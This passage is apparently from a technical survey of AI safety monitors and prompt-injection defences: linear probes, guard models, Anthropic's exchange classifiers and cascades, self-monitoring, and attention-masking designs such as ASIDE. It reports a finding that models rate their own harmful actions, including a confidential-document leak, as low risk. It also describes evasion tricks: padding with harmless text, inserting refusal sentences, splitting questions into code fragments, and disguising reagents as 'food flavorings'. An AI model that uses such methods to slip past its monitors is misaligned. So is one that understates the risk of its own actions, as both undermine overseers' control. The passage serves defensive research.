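Training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The score $z_t$ is called the logit. The probe raises an alarm when the probability passes a chosen threshold. For example, if $w = (1, -0.5)$ and $b = -1$, the activation (4, 2) has a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88.

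Probes need very little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion.

Once training ends, nothing a user types can change $w$ or $b$. But this protects only the probe's stored rules. Its input comes from a network that has already mixed the request with its context. If $x(r, c)$ is the activation for request $r$ in context $c$, then moving the request to context $c'$ changes the logit by

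$$z(r, c') - z(r, c) = w \cdot \big(x(r, c') - x(r, c)\big).$$

The logit stays the same only if the new context moves the activation at right angles to $w$. In the example, a story that moves the activation from (4, 2) to (5, 4) leaves the logit at 2, but one that moves it to (2, 2) lowers the logit to 0 and the probability to 0.5. A probe's design does not ensure that stories leave the logit unchanged.

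### Reading harm from attention heads

Song, Xie and Yin (2026), in *AISA*, trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head and followed the probes' predictions token by token through a harmful and a harmless prompt. The predictions shifted towards "harmless" during the system prompt, which encourages general helpfulness, and then changed with the content of the user's message. At the last marker token before the reply, the predictions from different heads largely agreed, especially when the prompt was harmful.

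AISA therefore reads only that last token. It averages the predictions from the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate on validation prompts. With Llama 2 13B, it classified 92.1% of prompts correctly on average across 13 datasets, about the same as GPT-5 mini. This average overstates AISA's performance, because five of the datasets came from the same collections as its training data. On one independent benchmark, AEGIS-2, GPT-5 mini scored 79.9% and AISA at most 75.3%.

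AISA works at the marker tokens, even though Chowdhury and colleagues found that role-play weakens the harm signal there. They measured the signal along the direction found with plain requests, whereas AISA's training data included nine kinds of automated jailbreak, so its probes could learn other signs of an attack, possibly including the style of the jailbreaks. The probes did not depend entirely on familiar examples, since the Llama 2 version also correctly classified 97% of prompts in a separate collection that included jailbreaks from real users.

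Song and colleagues could read the signal even in versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had trained to be uncensored or deliberately harmful. A monitor can therefore keep working after a model has lost much of its tendency to refuse. The researchers call the signal "safety awareness", though the model may not use it. AISA connects the signal to refusal by making refusal words more likely as the harm score rises, and it forces a refusal when the score exceeds 0.85. In an uncensored Mistral model, this cut the average harm score on HarmBench from 3.07 to 1.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. These refusals depend on the probe's reading, so they are only as resistant to context as that reading is.

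A monitor can also detect harmful prompts one step later, from the probabilities the model gives to the first token of its reply. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, picked the 500 tokens whose probabilities differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, and blocked prompts whose probabilities for those tokens resembled those of known harmful prompts. Tokens chosen with one model also worked in others. The method needs no access to activations, but the context can influence these probabilities through every layer of the network.

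### Vocabulary and length

A probe may react to alarming words rather than to harm. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another. The probes transferred better between models. Those trained on a base model separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well on two retrained successors, even though retraining had rotated the harm direction by up to 35 degrees.

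One remedy is to train the probe on only part of the information in the activations. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found the main directions along which activations differ between harmful and harmless personas, and trained probes only on the coordinates along those directions. Across ten datasets, these probes generalised better than probes with access to the full activations. The restriction removes some misleading cues, but a persona in the prompt may still shift the activations along the directions that the probe uses.

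Long inputs create a different problem for a simple probe that averages its logits over all tokens. If 20 harmful tokens score 6 each and 1,980 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.93, and the probe classifies the input as harmless. A user could avoid detection by adding pages of harmless text, even if that text left every activation on the harmful part unchanged.

Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and that training on long prompts required more than ten times the resources. They got better results with designs that use the highest score, either at single tokens or in windows of ten tokens, instead of averaging over the whole text. Using the highest score also gives some protection because, with a causal mask, text added later can raise that score but never lower it. Text placed before the harmful part can still lower it, and each extra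 token is another chance for a false alarm. The new designs did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

### Guard models and misleading text

A guard model has its own weights and activations, so a persona in the model it protects can't influence it through that model's residual stream, though it can still do so through the text.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful requests. Each guard judged a request alone and then together with five harmless Wikipedia passages, as in systems that look up documents before answering. The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and in 24% for the least stable guard. Because each verdict was either "safe" or "unsafe", this percentage is the measure $D$ from the formal test. On average, 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. One passage changed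 nearly as many verdicts as ten, so the length of the added text is probably not the main cause. When the guards judged replies instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed.

A single added sentence can mislead a guard more often if it resembles something in the guard's training data. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, inserted a sentence of refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", into harmful replies and left the harmful content unchanged. For 37.7% of the harmful replies, at least one of three such sentences, placed at the start, changed the verdict of the guard WildGuard-7B to harmless. Neutral sentences, including one about the capital of France, did so for only 0.7%. WildGuard had flagged only 67.4% of the replies before the insertions, so the refusal sentences changed its verdict on more than half of those it had flagged.

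WildGuard's training data may explain its sensitivity to the refusal sentences. The data included 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. The labels were presumably correct, but training on them didn't require the guard to distinguish a refusal from a harmful reply containing words of refusal. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe replies were hardly more sensitive to the refusal sentences than to the neutral ones. These guards also differ from WildGuard in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

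The effect grew as the sentence expressed refusal more completely. "I cannot" changed 4.6% of WildGuard's verdicts, and the full sentence changed 21.4%. A guard could change its harm verdict without classifying the reply as a refusal. When Qwen3Guard-8B switched a verdict to harmless, it also switched its separate refusal label only 18.6% of the time. Feng and colleagues suppressed a small set of attention heads and neurons in seven guards. This reduced the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4% while largely preserving the guards' ability to recognise real refusals, so the shortcut and the legitimate ability depend on partly different components.

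If the guard's task is to judge the harmful content, the added sentence is context and the changed verdict is penetration. But encapsulation would not prevent this error. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, an encapsulated visual system errs because it applies a normally reliable rule to misleading input. Similarly, a guard with access only to the reply would still read the added refusal and could make the same mistake.

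### The model as its own judge

Coding agents often review their own changes, and some systems ask a model whether its next action is safe. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate an action, holding the action fixed and changing where it appeared. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other versions, the model rated the action in the same reply that produced it or in the next turn.

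The probability that the monitor rated a randomly chosen working patch above a faulty one fell from 0.99 in a new conversation to 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same reply. Ratings rose more for faulty code than for working code, so a stricter threshold would not fully restore the monitor's ability to tell them apart. In a simulated email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

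The effect depended on where the action appeared in the conversation, while stating who wrote the code made little difference. In the coding test, the effect was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's code, the separation stayed at 0.99 in every format, so a developer who tests a self-monitor on prepared examples could miss the problem entirely. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently help.

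The simple remedy is to copy the action and the transcript into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. The monitor then has the same facts but is no longer continuing its own earlier turn, which removes one unwanted influence. The text in the transcript can still affect the verdict.

### From isolated replies to whole exchanges

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show that a monitor can read too little. They guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules, the constitution. An earlier version used one classifier for the prompt and another that read only the reply. The second was encapsulated from the prompt, because nothing in the prompt could change how it classified a given reply.

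Cunningham and colleagues found two ways round this system. One attack scatters fragments of a harmful question through harmless computer code and tells the model to reassemble them, so the prompt classifier doesn't detect the question. The other makes the reply hard for the reply classifier to interpret without the prompt, for example by telling the model to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings" so that the reply looks like a recipe. Such disguises can also make the model less accurate. Two attacks that combined both methods lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. But the gap between those scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

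Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then keeps reassessing the reply as the model writes it, with the prompt in view. To compare the systems, paid testers tried to build a single jailbreak that would work on eight weapons questions. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The exchange classifier did better, but it cost 50% more to run, so they went on to build two cheaper systems:

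| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last three systems had too few vulnerabilities to be ranked. Even the exchange classifier's two are not far below the roughly four expected at the old system's rate over the same number of attempts. But together, the three systems that read whole exchanges had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. A real improvement is therefore likely, although some of the target questions, the testers' rewards and the classifiers' underlying models also changed over the same period.

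### How the cascade works

In a cascade, a classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The first classifier can't refuse anything by itself, so a false alarm there only uses some extra computation, and developers can make the first classifier very sensitive. In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic.

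The final system uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange, and it passed on about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model. For those exchanges, the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{guard}}.$$

Training such a probe is awkward because it has to judge each reply while the model is still writing it, but the labels describe whole exchanges. Two exchanges may share a harmless opening and differ only in how they continue. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% on that opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead averaged the logits over 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$, and weighted the training loss towards the positions where the probe was most confident of harm:

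$$L = \sum_t a_t\, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}.$$

Here $y$ is the label for the exchange and $\ell$ is the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct label. A position with an average logit of 2 counts about 150 times as much as one with −3. The probe is therefore penalized very little for scoring the opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm.

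Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. It flagged one request in 2,000. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a jailbreak that made the model answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The paid testers had also found no such jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside that programme later broke it with universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort.

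### Why different kinds of monitor work well together

Adding a second monitor helps most when it catches what the first one misses. Cunningham and colleagues compared monitors on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The scores of the probe and a guard model were less correlated than those of two guard models. The probe and the guard model together also stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two guard models did together.

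A simple calculation shows why correlation matters. Suppose two monitors each miss a share $m$ of attacks, and their misses have correlation $\rho$. The share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1 - m).$$

If each misses 10%, both miss 1% when their errors are independent, but 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5.

The probe and the guards learned from the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from what they read. The model under attack must be able to interpret a disguised request to produce a useful answer. The probe reads that model's activations, which may reflect a meaning that a smaller guard misses in the text. Guards can also share a weakness. For example, WildGuard and the GuardReasoner models all had the refusal shortcut, so using them together could leave the same gap.

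These correlations come from existing jailbreaks, and an attacker who knew about both monitors could try to evade both at once. The cascade also loses some of the benefit of having two monitors, because an exchange that the probe scores low enough never reaches the guard, which might have caught the probe's mistake. Kramár and colleagues' version for Gemini relies on the probe when its score is very low or very high and uses a language model for scores in between. It made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

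### How much a monitor should read

The classifier that read only replies could not distinguish coded recipes from real ones, much as a mechanism that receives only the request can't distinguish the two users in the phone case. Reading more text removes such errors, but an attacker may have written some of the added text, and even harmless passages can change a guard's classification. The model can also affect what its monitors read. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

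Anthropic's results support reading the whole exchange when screening weapons questions. The exchange classifier refused about half as much real traffic as the system it replaced, and testers did not find it easier to break. Most of the refused traffic was probably harmless, so the extra context seems to have helped the classifier allow harmless requests as well as detect coded ones.

A developer could also run a sealed monitor alongside an open one and block the answer if either raises an alarm. The context could then add alarms but never cancel one from the sealed monitor. Cunningham and colleagues mention combining an exchange classifier with one that reads only replies, but they tested the exchange classifier alone. Their final system takes a weighted average of two scores, so a low score from one monitor can cancel the other's alarm. With a threshold of zero, a probe logit of −4 and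 a guard logit of 4 give −0.4, and the system lets the answer through despite the guard's alarm.

When an alarm from either monitor is enough to block a reply, false alarms from both block harmless replies, and a pharmacist couldn't overrule the sealed monitor by explaining why they asked. This approach therefore suits the few extreme harms for which a developer would accept a blanket refusal. The prompt can't change the sealed monitor's verdict on a given reply, but it can still lead the model to write a reply whose danger that monitor can't recognise.

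## Separating trusted from untrusted text inside the network

In an ordinary transformer, the causal mask already prevents a user's message from altering the activations of a system prompt that precedes it. Several newer designs also make the network treat text differently according to its source.

### Sealed rules and an open verdict

Let the system prompt $s$ occupy positions 1 to $m$, and let $u$ be all the text after it. Before the first layer, the vector at each position depends only on the token there. Now suppose that the vectors at positions 1 to $m$ depend only on $s$ as they enter some layer. For any position $i$ up to $m$, attention reads positions 1 to $i$, which all belong to the system prompt, and the MLP reads only position $i$. The vectors therefore still depend only on $s$ when they leave the layer. Applying this step to each layer in turn gives

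$$x_i^{(l)}(s, u) = x_i^{(l)}(s, u') \quad \text{for all } i \le m,$$

for every layer $l$ and any two texts $u$ and $u'$. This is non-interference, and it follows from the architecture alone. Providers rely on it when they compute a system prompt's activations once and reuse them for many users.

However, the model writes its reply at later positions, which attend to both $s$ and $u$. Suppose that one attention head at the last position gives the system prompt's rule about poisons a raw score of 2 and the user's request a score of 1. Attention converts scores into shares by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum, so the rule gets $e^2/(e^2 + e)$, or 73%. If the user adds a story of ten tokens that each score 1, the rule's share falls to 20%. The vector for the rule is the same in both cases, but it contributes much less to the reply when the story is added.

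In Fodor's terms, the mechanism's stored rules are therefore protected, but the process that applies them still draws on outside information, which can affect the verdict. The protection also covers only text that comes first. If a developer repeats a rule after the user's message, the activations on the repeated rule can depend on the user's story.

### Marking text as data

Most work on this problem aims to prevent prompt injection, in which a model obeys text in untrusted material as if it were an instruction. For example, an email assistant asked to summarise a message may instead carry out a command hidden in it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem partly to the embedding table, which assigns each token its starting vector. The word "send" starts as the same vector whether it comes from the user's instruction or from an email, so the network has to infer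 the word's role from the surrounding text.

ASIDE gives a token a different starting vector when it appears in data. It divides the usual vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (-x_2, x_1).$$

If the vector for "send" is (3, 1) in an instruction, the rotation turns it into (−1, 3) in data. Both vectors have the same length, and their dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so they are perpendicular. The rotation is fixed and adds no weights. The application labels text as instruction or data, since it knows which text came from the user and which from the inbox. An attacker can't change a label by typing special markers into an email.

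The researchers applied ASIDE to six base models with 7 to 13 billion weights and fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. For comparison, they gave the same training to models that used marker tokens and a written explanation to separate instructions from data. They then placed an unrelated command either among the instructions or in the data. A model's separation score is high if it obeys the command when it is among the instructions but not when it is in the data. ASIDE raised the score by 12 to 44 points, for example from 45.3% to 71.4% in Qwen3 8B. The models mostly remained as useful, although Mistral 7B fell from 45.0% to 25.3% on one of the two measures of usefulness.

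ASIDE also made prompt injection less successful, but unevenly. Averaged over the models, the success rate of attacks hidden in text fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark. On another, whose attacks tell the model to print "hacked", it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. Most of that improvement came from three models. In Qwen3 the rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1%, while in Llama 2 7B it hardly changed.

The label affects the model's behaviour. When the researchers left an injected command in the data but used unrotated vectors for it, the model obeyed it almost twice as often. But the label only adds information. Every later position can still attend to the rotated text, and training alone determines what the model does with that text. The attacks that still succeed show that a model can obey text despite having a reliable signal that the text is data.

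Before ASIDE, other researchers added a learned vector to each token to label its role. Zverev and colleagues found that a probe could read the role perfectly from this label at first, but in later layers did little better than with an ordinary model. Later work has tried to make the label last. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) adds such a vector at every layer. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) keeps the vector at the input and learns a second one for each role. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) uses a small network to compute each label from what the position already contains, which helps when several labels apply to the same text. All of these methods improve the labelling, but none stops later positions from reading the labelled text.

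In *Heads of Security* (2026), Shilov, Yang and colleagues, a team that includes three of ASIDE's developers, later adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The adapted model obeyed commands in data 8.7% of the time, down from 71.3%, but it largely lost the ability to use tools. On a benchmark of office tasks for AI agents, it completed 9 of 95 tasks with no attack present, while the original model completed about 60.

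In 79 of those tasks, no tool returned any output. Only outside text is rotated, so the model usually failed before it had any rotated text to read. The training data can't fully explain the failures either, because after a lighter form of fine-tuning on the same data, the model completed 64% of the tasks without the rotation and 8% with it. Learning to read rotated text seems to have impaired abilities that don't involve such text. Zverev and colleagues had tested only single exchanges without tools.

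### Blocking attention by trust level

A stricter design controls which text each position can read. Let $z_{ij}$ be the raw score that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The design adds a term $b_{ij}$ that depends only on the sources of the two tokens, so the share of attention becomes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij} + b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik} + b_{ik}}}.$$

With $b_{ij} = 0$ nothing changes, and with $b_{ij} = -\infty$ position $i$ can't read position $j$ at all.

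Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, proposed a mask of this kind called Contextual Integrity Verification. Each token carries a trust level, for instance 100 for the system prompt, 80 for the user and 20 for a web page, and a cryptographic signature prevents anyone from altering it. The main theorem concerns two positions $p$ and $q$, where $p$ has less trust than $q$. It states that the token at $p$ has no effect on the final activations at $q$:

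$$T_p < T_q \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{\partial H_q^{(N)}}{\partial e_p} = 0.$$

Here $T$ is the trust level, $e_p$ is the embedding at $p$, and $H_q^{(N)}$ is the activation at $q$ after all $N$ layers. For this to hold, the mask has to stop high-trust positions from attending to low-trust ones. The paper's mask instead sets $b_{ij} = -\infty$ when $T_i < T_j$, which stops position $i$ from attending to any position $j$ with higher trust.

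| Reader | Text to read | Mask as printed | Mask the theorem needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message (80) | System prompt (100) | Blocked | Allowed |
| User's message (80) | Web page (20) | Allowed | Blocked |
| Web page (20) | System prompt (100) | Blocked | Allowed |
| System prompt (100) | Web page (20) | Allowed | Blocked |

Security engineers call the printed rule "no read up". It protects secrets by preventing information in the system prompt from flowing into less trusted positions. The theorem requires "no read down", which protects trusted computation from contamination. The proof assumes that the mask blocks attention from $q$ to $p$ whenever $p$ is less trusted than $q$, but the printed formula allows it.

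Reversing the mask would repair the theorem but wouldn't protect the reply. In Gupta's design, each token of the reply takes the lowest trust level of anything before it, so a reply that follows a web page has a trust level of 20. Under the reversed mask, that reply can attend to everything before it, and the theorem doesn't cover it because the attacker's text is trusted no less than the reply. A developer could assign the reply a level of 100, but then it couldn't attend to the page the model is supposed to summarise. The printed mask is worse, since a reply at level 20 could attend to the web page but not to the system prompt or the user's request.

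When a prompt contains only a system prompt followed by a user's message, the reversed mask has no effect, because the causal mask already stops the system prompt's positions from attending to the user's text.

Gupta reports that none of 346 attack prompts succeeded against a protected Llama 3 8B, while about half succeeded against the original. The theorem doesn't cover the reply, so it can't explain this result. The paper also describes replacing the model's 20 layers, but Llama 3 8B has 32. Information could cross between trust levels in any layer without the mask.

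A hard mask can guarantee that the content of untrusted text doesn't affect the reply if it keeps every other position from reading that text. The induction from the causal mask then works again, since the reply's activations depend only on positions that never read the untrusted text. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes such a mask. Replacing the hidden passage with another of the same length in the same place leaves all activations outside it unchanged, and a built-in test checks that they match bit for bit. The paper also notes that Gupta's design lets the reply keep reading untrusted text.

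The veto achieves encapsulation by making the passage useless to the model, so it suits text the model should ignore completely, but not an email the model has to summarise.

### Limiting attention instead of blocking it

Setting $b_{ij}$ to a finite negative number reduces attention to untrusted text without blocking it. If untrusted text would otherwise get half of a head's attention, a value of −3 reduces its share to about 5%. An attacker who finds wording that raises the raw scores by 3 restores the original share, so this isn't non-interference.

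Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, built a model along these lines with four sources: the system prompt, the model's own words, the user, and untrusted material. They added a learned label to each token's embedding and a learned table of attention penalties, which all heads and layers share. Before training, the table penalizes only attention from the model's or the user's positions to untrusted text. They gave the system prompt's positions no penalty because the causal mask already protects them.

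With Llama 3 8B, injected commands succeeded at most 0.03% of the time on three benchmarks that differed from the training data. With the same attack training but without the new components, they succeeded 0.3% to 8.6% of the time. Two attacks that used the model's weights to search for effective wording succeeded less than 2% of the time. Removing the attention penalties from the finished model but keeping the labels raised success rates on the three benchmarks to between 68% and 90%, far above those of the original model. The protection in this design therefore came from restricting attention.

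The tests made the task easier than it would be in practice. In the training data and the matching test set, the researchers inserted a command into a harmless passage and labelled only the command as untrusted, so the label marked where the attack was. A real application can detect only that a whole web page came from outside. If the whole page is labelled untrusted, the penalty also applies to its useful content, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

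Shilov and colleagues gave each attention head its own penalties. They reasoned that some heads help the model follow instructions while others retrieve facts, so a model could stop obeying a web page and still be able to read it. They froze the original weights and trained only the penalties, which total 46,080 numbers in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The system prompt, the user's message and the model's own words count as trusted, and tool output usually counts as untrusted.

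The attackers used to test this design had learned by trial and error to write effective injections. The strongest succeeded 97% of the time against the original GPT-OSS-20B, 85% against a version protected by SecAlign, a leading fine-tuning defence, and 10% against the new design. The attacker trained directly against the new design did worse than one trained against SecAlign, probably because it succeeded too rarely to learn much. A better training method might therefore find stronger attacks.

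Attackers who could use the model's weights fared better. They needed about three times as much computing to break the new design in half of the test cases, but it did not stop them.

In the tests, separate penalties for different heads worked better than a single penalty for all heads. With a single penalty, 1.5% of fixed attacks on the office tasks succeeded, and the model completed only 50.8% of the tasks under attack. With separate penalties, 1.1% of attacks succeeded, and the model completed 59.6% of the tasks. A stronger single penalty reduced completion to 22.6%. Separate penalties still reduced performance on a harder set of agent tasks, where the protected Llama completed 18.3% with no attack present, compared with 33.7% for the original.

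Training made most heads read less untrusted text, but a minority read more of it. To find out what the heads in this minority do, the researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and report any injected commands. The original model reported 11% of them. With the learned settings applied only to those heads, it reported 28%, and with all the settings active, it reported 3%. The full defence made the model less likely to obey an injection, but also less likely to warn the user about one, since a model that reads less of an attacker's text has less evidence of an attack.

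### Safety functions in separate weights

Another way to separate a safety function from the rest of a model is to give it its own weights. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small additional network for safety. This network can classify a prompt and reply as safe or unsafe, or steer what the model writes. Developers can adjust the steering from no effect to full effect.

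The adapter takes the main model's internal activations as additional input, which lets a small network match a guard model as large as the main model. The adapter is functionally specialised but not encapsulated, because a story can affect it through those activations, just as it can affect a frozen probe. Its separate weights mainly help when training continues, because a developer can update the main model without overwriting them, although the adapter may then make errors on the new activations.

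### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can make an ordinary transformer perfectly safe from prompt injection. They focus on what they call control decisions: whether to refuse, use a tool, write to memory, or pass a request to a different policy. Let $Y_{\text{ctrl}}(s, u)$ be the probabilities of these decisions given a trusted prompt $s$ and untrusted text $u$. A model has Semantic-Faithful Control if

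$$u \equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; Y_{\text{ctrl}}(s, u) = Y_{\text{ctrl}}(s, u'),$$

where $u \equiv u'$ means that the two texts have the same relevant meaning. The model may refuse a request because of what it asks, but not because of how the user encoded it. The proof needs only a narrow idea of sameness, on which two texts are equivalent if they differ in encoding, lookalike characters or added gibberish.

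Semantic-Faithful Control is different from encapsulation. A persona or an argument adds meaning, so a model could have perfect Semantic-Faithful Control and still comply with a harmful request framed as part of a crime novel. A detector that ignores all context could recognise a harmful request in plain text but miss the same request in code, which would violate Semantic-Faithful Control. The property rules out disruption by meaningless strings, but not influence by meaningful context, which is the kind that most resembles cognitive penetration.

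The argument has three parts. The first concerns whether a network can tell from a vector alone if it came from trusted or untrusted text. Suppose both sources are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is then

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce vectors with identical probabilities and 1 if they never produce the same vector. In an invented example, there are only three possible vectors. Trusted text produces them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and untrusted text with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ × (0.5 + 0 + 0.5) = 0.5, so even the best classifier is wrong 25% of the time.

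The starting vectors of trusted and untrusted text clearly overlap, since the same word has the same embedding wherever it appears. Pant and colleagues found that 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also occurred in users' messages. But this establishes very little, because you can't tell who wrote a word like "the" from the word alone. Refusals depend on activations in later layers, which also reflect a token's position and everything before it. Pant and colleagues assume, without proof, that the two sources overlap in these activations too. They say their main result doesn't need this assumption, but their proof of the error bound uses it for later activations, and the main proof relies on that bound.

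The assumption is doubtful in its exact form. Because of the causal mask, a fixed system prompt of 500 tokens produces the same 500 vectors in a given layer every time. The two sources overlap only if a user's text reproduces one of those vectors exactly, which is unlikely because the user's text comes later and has different text before it. A weaker version is more plausible, since a real network could fail to distinguish vectors that are merely close.

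Pant and colleagues offer measurements from Llama 3.1 8B as support. They used a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy to compare the average activations of 300 system prompts and 300 user messages, and concluded that the two never separate fully. This statistic can't establish overlap, because two sources that always produce different but neighbouring vectors have a discrepancy near zero even though their total variation distance is 1.

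The second part, control-path exposure, is sound but limited. If the position that determines a refusal gives any attention to untrusted text, that text enters the computation. This is unavoidable in any model that answers a user's question at that position. But the text doesn't necessarily control the decision, because later weights may not use the information that attention brought in.

In the third part, Pant and colleagues note that one request has infinitely many encodings and training covers only finitely many, so good behaviour on the training examples can't guarantee good behaviour on all the others. This is correct, but the final step of the main proof moves from "the model cannot guarantee the same decision" to "the decisions differ", which doesn't follow. A transformer could read the user's text but have output weights that always lead to refusal. Its control decisions would never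 vary, so it would have perfect Semantic-Faithful Control, and anyone could confirm this by inspecting the weights. Such a model would be useless, but it shows that sharing a representation doesn't by itself make the property impossible.

The claim that remains is that training and testing on examples can't certify that a model handles every encoding correctly. The meaningless strings that disrupt refusal show that some models do fail on some inputs. In Pant and colleagues' own small test, however, five kinds of injection changed the tone and length of two models' replies but never got either model to comply.

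The theorem doesn't cover three kinds of architecture. The first has separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, which exchange information only through a restricted interface. The second uses typed attention or hard masks to keep untrusted text from influencing control decisions, and the third leaves those decisions to a policy engine outside the model. Falling outside the theorem doesn't prove that these architectures are secure. With separate encoders, security depends on what the interface lets through. If the untrusted side can pass on only one of eight labels, an attacker can influence the trusted side in at most eight ways, whatever the document contains, but if it can pass on a free-form summary, that summary can include an injected command.

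Pant and colleagues also cite ASIDE as providing the separation they mean. ASIDE gives instructions and data different starting vectors, so the error bound for those vectors falls to nearly zero. But control-path exposure remains, because the reply still depends on the rotated text, and two encodings of the same email still produce different rotated vectors. A model that can identify the source of a text won't necessarily respond to it correctly.

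Hard masks have a more basic problem with refusal, because the mechanism has to read a request to decide whether to refuse it. Pant and colleagues say that a model would be useless if none of its control positions could read the user's text. A mask could still work for some other decisions. For example, whether an assistant may send email could depend on the user's instruction alone, so a mask could hide the inbox from that decision.

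### Harmful requests from a legitimate source

These designs assume that the danger comes from a different source than the instructions. That fits a command hidden in an email, but not a user who asks for a poison recipe as part of a crime novel. The persona, the story and the request all come from the user, so they have the same label. In the design with separate penalties for each head, the user's whole message counts as trusted, so the penalties on untrusted text do not apply to it.

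Zhang and colleagues tested jailbreaks, and the success rate fell from as much as 41% to zero in three models. But they placed each jailbreak in the untrusted channel, next to a harmless task from a permitted source, so the model only had to ignore the jailbreak and do the harmless task. When a user types a jailbreak directly, it arrives through the user's own channel, and the jailbreak itself is the task the model has been given.

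A developer could instead label the user's message as data and treat only the system prompt as instructions. Zverev and colleagues used this arrangement in tests where users tried to make a model break a rule, such as keeping a password secret. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, ASIDE reduced the attacks' success rate by about 9 points on two of four benchmarks and by about 3 on another, with no change on the fourth. This can help with a narrow rule the developer has written in advance. But a general assistant has to follow the user's message as well as examine it, so labelling the message as data would defeat the assistant's purpose.

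Labelling the story as data and the request as an instruction would be closer to what encapsulation requires, but either the application or the model has to tell them apart. The application can't do this by source, because both are in the same message, and a user can merge the two by asking for the recipe in the toxicologist's own words. The model has to read the whole message first, so the story could influence which parts it labels as data.

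Outside text raises the opposite problem, because a model sometimes should act on it. Shilov and colleagues give the example of installing software, where the user wants the assistant to follow the package's instructions. Their method enforces a boundary that the application supplies, but it doesn't decide which sources deserve trust. Untrusted text can also help a model judge whether a request is harmful, for instance if a document in the user's files describes a plan to poison a relative.

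## Deciding outside the model

A developer can also move a decision from the model to ordinary code. Suppose a program lets an assistant send files only to addresses on a fixed list. A cleverly written email may get the model to try another address, but the program will block the attempt because that address isn't on the list. Pant and colleagues' inseparability theorem does not cover designs of this kind. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose the guiding principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. Several of their designs divide the work between two models.

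### Sending a file to an address in an email

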